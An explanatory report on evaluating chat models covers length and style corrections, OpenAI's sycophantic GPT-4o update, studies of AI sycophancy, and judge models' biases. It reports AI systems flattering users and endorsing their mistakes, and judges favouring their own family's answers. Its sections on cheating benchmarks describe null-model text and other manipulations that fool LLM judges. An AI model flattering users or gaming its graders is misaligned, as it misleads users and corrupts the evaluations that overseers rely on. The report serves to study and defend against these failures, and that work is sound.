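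Here d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, and φ is the judge's weight on length for that model. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from more padding. The last term accounts for the baseline being better at some instructions, such as coding, than at others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

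They tested the correction by asking models to answer "with as much detail as possible". The table shows how many percentage points this added to each model's usual win rate.

| Model | Gain without correction | Gain with correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 14.3 | 1.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.6 | 2.7 |

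So the correction nearly removed the gain for two models and left the others with half to three-quarters of it. It also reduced the penalty for brevity but did not remove it. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate fell from 50% to 22.9% without the correction and to 41.9% with it.

The rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.07). Arena didn't yet correct for style, so its ratings still reflected people's preference for longer answers. The closer match suggests that the judge had overvalued length even more than people did, but the corrected score may still have been biased toward length.

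The correction also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the many losses to the short answers' length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The altered answers scored 3.7% on the uncorrected benchmark and 25.9% on the corrected one. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected score.

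AlpacaEval is now mainly of historical interest, because its instructions were simple and its judge and baseline date from 2023. Arena's style control applied its length correction to human votes and extended it to layout. Later benchmarks with LLM judges use harder prompts, as in Arena-Hard, or written rubrics, as in OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench, which has its own length adjustment.

### What the correction gets wrong

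Correcting for style can remove credit for substance. Someone who asks why their code crashes may vote for the longer answer because it explains the cause, and the correction will attribute part of that win to length. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. It acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said it wanted to run randomised trials. A trial could isolate the effect of headings, for example, by showing voters the same answer with and without them.

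Scale AI's ranking is a clearer example, because it also corrects for loading time. Its users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but slow models may have written better answers. Its data shows that versions of Claude that reason at length before answering did better on hard prompts. Correcting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. If those answers won on merit, the correction lowered the model's rank for writing better answers.

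Developers can also exploit any feature that isn't in the formula. Meta's experimental Llama 4 still ranked high with style control, but it fell further when LMArena also controlled for tone and emojis in an April 2025 study. Grok 3 also fell, while Claude 3.7, which has a plainer tone, rose. LMArena could keep adding terms, but humour, false confidence and agreement with the user are much harder to measure than the number of headings.

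Finally, the correction uses the same weight for every request of a given kind, even though a person looking up a museum's opening hours doesn't want the essay that might suit a question about its history. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on its search ranking differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it made the uncorrected ratings the default for search while it studied the difference. The same problem must exist to some degree within ordinary chat, where a model that writes at length only when the request calls for it loses some of the credit for doing so.

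### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Counting tokens and headings can't detect it. If a user asks whether they were wrong to shout at their sister, "You had every right to" is about as long as "You owe her an apology".

OpenAI failed to catch sycophancy in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

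OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

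Before release, OpenAI tested the update offline with fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, comparing thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

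OpenAI based its decision on the numbers and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about a day later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement about the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

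The A/B test was a poor check on this change. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then tested it partly by counting those ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. Only the expert testers provided a check that was fairly independent of users' approval and the existing tests, and OpenAI overruled them.

OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems such as sycophancy or deception even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. OpenAI published no figures from its tests and called its explanation an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

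### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one experiment, 800 people each described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with a chat model over eight rounds. Some used a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models did, and others used one that didn't.

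People rated the sycophantic version's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. An experiment with 804 people who read about hypothetical conflicts found larger effects on both. Cheng and colleagues published a version of this work in *Science* in March 2026, with a third experiment and 2,405 participants in all.

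*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which talking to agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants still rated the sycophantic answers as better, and in one case saw the sycophantic models as less biased.

More flattery doesn't always win more approval, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to be objective, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no such instructions. Naveed and Fain measured how often each version ended up with the right answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the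 versions and rated it on five-point scales.

| Version | Right answers after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People clearly liked the objective version least, but they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default. Perhaps the default was already agreeable enough. If so, a developer can't keep gaining approval just by adding flattery.

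The study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no right answer and the participants never saw the TruthfulQA conversations. The instructions also changed both the model's manner and its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its disagreement. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good whichever version they used, although the tasks may have been too easy to show a difference.

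### Sycophancy in Arena's votes

These experiments asked people to rate one model at a time. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) looked at votes between two answers. An LLM judge graded 12,759 cases from Chatbot Arena in which the user had made a claim. It scored how far each answer agreed with the user, from a strong challenge to explicit validation, and recorded whether the claim was sound.

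The winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4% of cases, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. When the answers differed, voters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. This may not be a preference for flattery, because agreeing with a user who is right is correct. For sound factual claims, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 14.2 points.

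The gap rose to a more worrying 23.4 points for users' claims about morality or relationships that the judge considered invalid. The paper reports such breakdowns only for groups of more than 100 cases. For a group near that minimum, the margin of error would be roughly 13 points either way, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. It also depends on the judge's view of which moral claims are invalid, though the judge matched human labels on about 92% of the examples the researchers checked.

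The instructions people are given seem to matter as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis on Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries compared answers for a study of differing values. The overall gap was only 1.5 points, and for invalid moral claims it was slightly negative, at −2.3. The prompts and answers also differed from Arena's, so this doesn't prove that better instructions would fix the problem, but it suggests that Arena's result doesn't reflect a fixed human preference.

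### How sycophantic are current models?

Sycophancy was still common in the 2026 measurements. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on questions with two options, where 50% would be neutral. They also asked it to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical work. When the user said they really liked the piece, the feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model from early 2026, so the strongest models may do better.

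Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite undue agreement. Adding a profile of the user just before each message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Many chat products now remember things about their users, so a test that gives the model no information about the user probably understates how sycophantic the model is in use.

A test that only penalizes agreement would also reward a model for being needlessly disagreeable. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A good test therefore needs cases where the user is right and the model loses marks for contradicting them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader records this mistake separately.

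### Are users the right judges?

The case against crowd votes is that people vote on their first impression of an answer, before they have seen its consequences. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to conversations that left them less willing to make up with someone. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, adds that features such as bulleted lists may please Arena's voters without making the model better. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expressed a similar view after the Llama 4 episode, saying in an interview that Willison quotes that people need to be careful with such benchmarks and that Meta would be guided primarily by its products.

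The case for trusting users' votes is that users are often the best judges of the answers they ask for. If someone wants a speech for their father's retirement, they know the father and the audience, and a warm tone may be what they need. Correcting their vote for warmth would replace their judgement with the evaluator's. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

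Defenders of crowd votes can also question the standard that critics use. One of Cheng and colleagues' main tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. When the forum had decided against the poster, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time. But the forum's verdict is itself a crowd vote, by strangers who have read only one side of the story, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human comparisons probably reflect American norms. The models' answers still look too lenient, but the test partly defines sycophancy as being more lenient than Reddit users.

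The GPT-4o episode supports both sides. Users in a small trial approved of the model, which helped persuade OpenAI to release it, but feedback from wider use helped reveal its excessive flattery within days. Users seem able to recognise such flattery, at least when many of them have time to get tired of it. People who vote after a single answer don't have that time.

Users should have the final say on whether an answer suited them, but their approval is weak evidence that it was true, and weaker still that it was fair to someone outside the conversation, such as the sister. Truth and fairness need separate tests, even if a model that passes them loses some votes. Karpathy has proposed replacing votes with the choices people make when they are paying, using figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between companies' models. That would reduce the influence of quick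 first impressions, and a business paying for a model that gives wrong answers has good reason to switch. It may help less with personal advice, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to go back to the model that flattered them.

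## Can a language model judge chat quality without being fooled?

An LLM judge can cheaply rank models of clearly different quality, about as reliably as a single human rater. It is much less reliable when two answers are close in quality. It also tends to favour answers from its own model family, and people who try to fool it often succeed.

### A judged comparison, step by step

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a benchmark that a developer could use to check whether its new model beats an older one. Both models answer the same prompt, such as a request for a program that sorts photos by date. Software puts the prompt and both answers into a template with instructions for the judge, which is also a language model. The judge writes its own solution, then compares the two answers and rates them on a five-point scale,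 from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other.

The software then swaps the answers and repeats the comparison. The 500 prompts produce 1,000 verdicts, and a strong preference counts for more than a slight one. The Bradley–Terry model converts the verdicts into a win rate against the older model, and randomly resampling the verdicts gives a confidence interval. Testing one model cost about $20.

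MT-Bench, which is older, offers two methods. In the first, the judge also sees each pair of answers in both orders, and a model wins only if the judge prefers its answer both times. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, the judge picks model A in both orders on 45, model B in both orders on 25, and whichever answer comes first on the other 30. Those 30 count as ties worth half a win to each model, so A scores 60%. Swapping the order stops position from deciding which model is ahead, but the judge's picks on those 30 prompts don't help compare the models.

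In the second method, the judge marks each reply separately out of ten, and a model's score is its average over 160 replies. This needs far fewer judgements when there are many models, but it can miss small differences. Zheng and colleagues also found that the judge needs the whole conversation in one prompt, because GPT-4 sometimes lost track of what the model had said earlier when they split the two turns.

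### How Arena-Hard chose its prompts

Li, Chiang and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts from Arena. They removed duplicates, longer conversations and prompts in languages other than English, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had. These qualities were similar to the criteria for Arena's hard prompts. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six of the qualities and topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five. They then took two prompts from each of 250 randomly chosen topics.

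The sorting cost about $500, while GPQA, a set of 500 expert-written science questions, cost more than $120,000 to create. The filter makes the test harder but also narrower. Game development and mathematical proofs scored high and advice on flirting by text scored low, so Arena-Hard leans towards technical work, although programming made up only 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages described earlier.

### Separability and agreement

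Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Li, Chiang and colleagues measured it on 20 models, or 190 pairs.

The second measure, agreement with confidence, compares the benchmark with Arena's human votes. A pair of models scores 1 if the benchmark and the votes both separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either doesn't separate them. The measure is the average score over all pairs.

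| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs separated, of 190 | 166 (87.4%) | 158 (83.2%) | 43 (22.6%) |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Rank correlation with Arena | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

MT-Bench ranks the models in nearly the right order, but its scores rarely let us conclude with confidence that one model is better than another. A rank correlation alone would not show this uncertainty.

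The agreement figures don't quite fit the definition, under which a benchmark's average can't exceed the share of pairs it separates. Arena-Hard separates 87.4% of pairs, yet its agreement is 90.9%. The calculation probably left out pairs that Arena's own votes couldn't separate.

The often-quoted 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and Arena comes from a more favourable comparison, in which both rankings use style control and the Arena ranking covers only hard English prompts. The 20 models also ranged from Llama-2-70B to GPT-4 Turbo, and any benchmark would separate fewer pairs among 20 models of similar strength. Because Arena-Hard is checked against Arena's votes, a judge isn't penalised for repeating the voters' mistakes.

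### What "over 80% agreement" meant

The best-known result from Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study is that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to MT-Bench questions. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

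Those figures leave out every comparison in which either judge called a tie, including those where GPT-4 contradicted itself after the swap. That removed 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Guessing would give 33%.

Leaving out ties flatters an unreliable judge, as the results on 3,000 Arena votes show.

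| Judge | Agreement with voters, ties left out | Comparisons remaining | Agreement, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude-v1 | 84% | 48% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 51% | 54% |

Average agreement also depends on which models the judge compares. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were close, and nearly always when one was far better. A study with several weak models will therefore report high agreement, but a developer choosing between two strong models should expect closer to 70%.

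High agreement doesn't show that a judge resists gaming, either. The padded lists described earlier nearly always fooled Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, yet both models agreed with voters on more than 80% of untied comparisons. Agreement studies use answers from models that weren't designed to exploit the judge, so its weaknesses seldom affect the result.

### Judges follow the order of the answers

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4's verdicts were consistent for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5's for 46.2% and Claude-v1's for 23.8%. Inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured the answer shown first.

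Later judges have the same problem. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models from 2024 as judges on 194 prompts. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases overall, and in 78.8% for the judge from Google's Gemma 2 family. Random choices would change the winner only half the time, so these judges were often following position rather than guessing.

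Position bias differs between judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. *WARP* (2026) used five judges from different companies and counted a judge's contradictory verdicts as ties. Claude Sonnet 4 had ties in 46% of comparisons, though some of those answers may really have been equally good. When the judges picked a winner, they agreed 85% to 100% of the time.

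These judges date from 2025 or earlier. The latest models may be less biased, but researchers still take precautions. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (October 2026) judges every pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as ties, as MT-Bench did.

### Judges favour their own family

In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 as a judge gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own answers a win rate about 25 points higher. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was bias, because their data was limited and the judges favoured some other models too. A judge may also rank its own answer first because it is the best.

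One way to measure a judge's bias toward its own answers is to compare how it ranks them with how other models rank the same answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* with eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. If a model ranks its own answer third and the other seven rank it fourth on average, the bias is one place.

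All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). Giving the judges explicit criteria didn't remove the bias, and naming the models reduced it by only 0.09 places. The bias was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and didn't clearly change with conversation length. The other judges' average isn't a true measure of an answer's quality, so we can't tell from the study how many rankings were wrong. But since all eight current models showed the bias, it is probably not an accident.

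Awuni and colleagues found a similar effect between different models of the same family. A model received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from other judges. This difference is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval top ten they used for comparison.

How biased a judge appears toward its own model family depends a good deal on the statistic used. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others made Qwen look very biased and Yi almost neutral, because Qwen was the strongest family and Yi the weakest. Comparing different judges of the same answers showed a bias of 7.6 points for both families.

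Familiarity may explain much of this bias. Text from a judge's own model family was more predictable to the judge, and controlling for predictability reduced the measured bias by 61%. This is only a correlation, but familiarity would explain why hiding the models' names doesn't help.

Other 2026 tests mostly point the same way:

- In *UXBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave GPT models win rates of 76% to 83% against strong rivals, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also favoured itself. Claude Opus 4.7 was harder on Claude models than other judges were.
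- In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, judges were somewhat less likely to call their own family's answers unacceptable, even after allowing for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate.

A researcher comparing only two versions of one model can avoid most of the problem. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* uses GPT-5.1 to judge answers that all came from GPT-5.1, so any bias toward its own writing favours neither side.

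### Do a judge's standards shift between comparisons?

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges are consistent, which can be measured without knowing which answers are better. For each of 650 questions, judges compared all 15 pairs of six answers, in both orders. The answers came from six models of very different strength in the easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set.

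Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of 13 judges, but it still gave contradictory verdicts on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones when the order was swapped. GPT-5-Chat did so on 14% and 44%. Graduate students disagreed on 33% of hard pairs, but this isn't a fair comparison because different students saw the two orders, so the figure measures disagreement between people rather than how often one judge was inconsistent.

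Feng and colleagues think that judges apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question, which they call situational preference. For example, a judge might reward brevity in one comparison and detail in the next. To test this, they had the judge write its criteria once for each question and use them for every pair. Contradictory verdicts fell by 16.1%. This modest effect supports the idea, but thinking about criteria first may also help in other ways.

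Their second measure gives the idea less support. If standards shift a lot, a judge should often prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Feng and colleagues calculated how many of a judge's 30 verdicts per question they would have to change to get a consistent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, the number was about 4.1. But each pair with contradictory verdicts needs at least one change, which accounts for about 3.8 of these. Most of the inconsistency they measured therefore seems to arise within a pair, when the order of the answers changes or the judge wavers, rather than between pairs.

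### An irrelevant answer that beat the best models

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model" in three tests judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The null model gave the same irrelevant response to every prompt. A person would never have voted for it, but GPT-4 Turbo gave it top scores in all three tests.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
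|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, first turn, out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Several of the usual precautions failed. The researchers prepared the text without using the benchmarks' prompts, so keeping those prompts secret would not have stopped it. Swapping the order of the answers didn't stop it either, because they had designed it to win from both positions. AlpacaEval's length correction even raised the text's score, from 76.9% to 86.5%, because the text was short.

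The researchers tested two further defences. With the small model Llama-3-8B as the judge, text prepared using reworded versions of the judge's instructions still won 92.1% under the original instructions. A filter for improbable strings of words let through a version that had scored 76.8%.

A judge can agree well with people and still be fooled. Llama-3-70B matched the majority of human raters 68.8% of the time, slightly more often than a single person did, but text tuned for that judge won 95.1% of its comparisons.

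A developer is unlikely to try exactly this, because anyone who read a few of the null model's answers would notice the fraud. Real answers with a little manipulative text added would be harder to spot. When the researchers added their text to GPT-3.5's answers, the model's win rate with Llama judges rose above 90%. A developer could also exploit a judge by accident, by training a model on the judge's scores. The judges tested were from 2024. Newer ones may well resist this particular text, but knowing how safe they are would require testing them against new attempts to fool them.

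### Fifteen attacks and eight defences

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested a wider range of manipulation. They had a small language model write deliberately poor answers and checked by hand that they were poor. They then altered the answers with 15 kinds of attack to see whether 13 judge models rated them higher.

The strongest attack raised the poor answer's score 94.6% of the time when a judge scored it alone. When the judge compared it with a good answer, the poor one won 51.1% of the time. Comparison is therefore safer, but still unreliable. The 94.6% figure also counts any increase, however small. Attacks on GPT-5 raised scores 82.8% of the time, but only by an average of about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

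Attacks worked best on open-ended tasks. They made judges choose the worse summary about 70% of the time, compared with about 30% for logic, maths and factual questions. This is a problem for judging chat, where most requests have no single right answer.

None of the eight defences worked well in every respect. The strongest one, which broke the text into different pieces before the judge read it, cut the attack success rate from about 60% to 17% but badly distorted the scores of honest answers. Having another language model screen the answers cut the success rate to 27% but wrongly rejected a third of the honest ones. Clearer instructions and markers around the answers left honest scores almost unchanged but hardly reduced the success rate.

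The wording of the judge's instructions also mattered. One attack on the small model Mistral-7B succeeded 37.5% of the time with one instruction template and 96.3% with another. A benchmark maker therefore can't assume a judge is safe just because the same model did well in another test.

### Which remedies help?

The remedies deal with different weaknesses, and the evidence for some of them is thin.

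| Remedy | Best evidence for it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped order | Cancels a constant preference for one position | Can turn around half of the verdicts into ties |
| Panel of judges | 2% to 13% fewer contradictions than its best member | Members can share biases |
| Trained judge | 21% to 35% fewer contradictions for five of six models | No safer against attacks on average |
| Reasoning first | Maths grading errors fell from 14 to 6 in 20 | No consistent protection against attacks |
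| Reference answer | Maths grading errors fell from 14 to 3 in 20 | Needs a question with a checkable answer |
| Independent critic | More accurate verdicts in three of five tests | No gain in the other two |

Panels of judges help most when their members come from different companies. On Arena-Hard, combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro raised the rank correlation with Arena to 0.965, from 0.932 and 0.952 for the two judges alone, and reduced their bias toward models from their own families. But the choice of members can decide a result. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's members altered 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel balanced between families.

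In Feng and colleagues' tests, most small models became more consistent after being trained to judge, although one became 10% worse. The best trained judge still gave contradictory verdicts on 44% of hard pairs, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training. Using a stronger general model may therefore help more than training a small one.

Giving the judge a reference answer has the clearest benefit, but only for a narrow range of questions. In 2023, GPT-4 often accepted wrong solutions to maths problems it could solve itself, because the answers it was judging misled it. Having it write its own solution first helped, but it sometimes copied the mistake. Zheng and colleagues got the best results by having GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing the answers, then giving it that solution as a reference. Their test used only ten problems, each judged in two orders. A reference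 answer would probably have helped the judge catch Vicuna's error about interest rates, but it can't help decide which of two retirement speeches is more moving.

### When does debate help?

Studies of debate seem to conflict because they test two different procedures. Feng and colleagues tested one in which copies of a single model play different roles and discuss the answers. This usually made judgments worse. Contradictions on hard pairs rose from 39% to 65% for one small Qwen model, though they fell from 65% to 52% for a larger one.

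In the other procedure, a stronger model criticises an answer and a weaker one judges it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles with known solutions. In three of five pairings, the critic improved the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 points (measured by macro-F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight), mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. A single independent critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added little.

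Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the criticism instead of trusting it. With five pairings, this explanation is plausible but not established. It is also unclear whether debate works for chat, where a judge often can't check a criticism by running a program.

Language model judges can be too easily persuaded. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to repeat 200 verdicts, and only two changed. But when the researchers argued for the answer that the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts flipped, and claiming that experts disagreed raised this to 74%. In a second test, they chose which answer to argue for regardless of the judge's verdict, and 19.4% flipped. A benchmark that uses only one verdict avoids this problem, but a debate in which a confident speaker addresses the judge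 may not.

### Checking the judge against people

People are too slow and expensive to replace LLM judges, but they can check a sample. Feng and colleagues estimate that the 19,500 verdicts in a full run of their test cost less than $7 with a cheap model, but would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days with human experts. Having people check 400 comparisons would cost much less, and would measure an agreement rate of 80% to within about 4 percentage points.

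Such a check can reveal a poor judge that otherwise seems adequate. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers label 400 pairs without knowing which models wrote the answers, then excluded one researcher under quality criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, and the panel of LLM judges matched their verdict on only 57.1% of those. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched 42.1%.

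Checking a model judge against human choices shows less when people disagree with each other. If two careful readers agree on only two-thirds of the pairs, a judge that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong. When a question has a right answer, it is better to check the judge against that answer than against readers' votes.

Which pairs of answers the sample contains matters more than how many. A random sample will contain many easy pairs, on which almost any judge does well. A better one would include close pairs, answers from the judge's own family, and good answers altered to include a factual error, padding or an appeal to the judge. The benchmark maker would need to repeat the check whenever the judge or its instructions change, and add new kinds of manipulation as people discover them.

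## Do written rubrics make grading harder to game?

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a judge uses to grade an answer. A good rubric makes an LLM judge more accurate and less swayed by length and layout. But it also lets developers see what earns points, and models trained on rubrics tend to write long answers that cover as many points as possible. A length penalty offsets part of this, but there is little evidence so far for the other remedies.

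### How a rubric becomes a score

The judge decides, for each criterion, whether the answer meets it. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, then applies this rule:

score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones / total positive points available

A negative criterion describes something the answer should avoid, so meeting it costs points. For example, suppose a parent writes that their four-year-old has had a temperature of 39°C since this morning but is drinking and watching cartoons, and asks whether to take her to hospital. A doctor might write these four criteria:

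| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | +10 | Met | Met |
| Says that an alert child who is drinking can usually stay at home | +6 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to take a temperature properly | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Uses medical terms without explaining them | −3 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 16/20 = 80% | 17/20 = 85% |

The short answer opens with "Probably not" and then lists the warning signs. The long answer discusses thermometers and the immune system before it gets to the hospital question, but it scores higher because it covers everything. The doctor could add a criterion for answering the question first, but would have to foresee the problem.

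### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation, and 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped build it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Some conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to expose models' weaknesses. The model under test writes only the next reply. Each conversation has its own rubric, so the criteria can cover what that particular patient needs.

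According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1, which does the grading, agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. That is a reasonable standard when doctors differ. But like other agreement studies, this one doesn't show how well the model grades answers designed to get high scores from it.

Early scores from OpenAI separated the models well:

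| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Criteria validated by at least two physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

GPT-4o scored zero on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. Its actual average may have been negative, because HealthBench reports any average below zero as zero.

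GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o on the full benchmark, but surprisingly only 7 points higher on the criteria that at least two physicians had validated (last column). Most of the difference between the models therefore seems to come from the other criteria. Those may be more demanding, but it would be useful to know how many of them a second physician would endorse.

### HealthBench Professional

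In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help doctors with their work. Physicians wrote the conversations while testing a chat assistant for clinicians, and OpenAI selected 525 of the 15,079. Of these, 236 ask for advice on patient care, 147 for help with research and 142 for help with writing, according to Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*. At least three physicians had to settle each example, over three rounds of review.

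About a third of the conversations come from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses, and the selection over-represents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). This should delay saturation, but it also means that a score of 60% is weak evidence of how often the model handles a doctor's ordinary request well.

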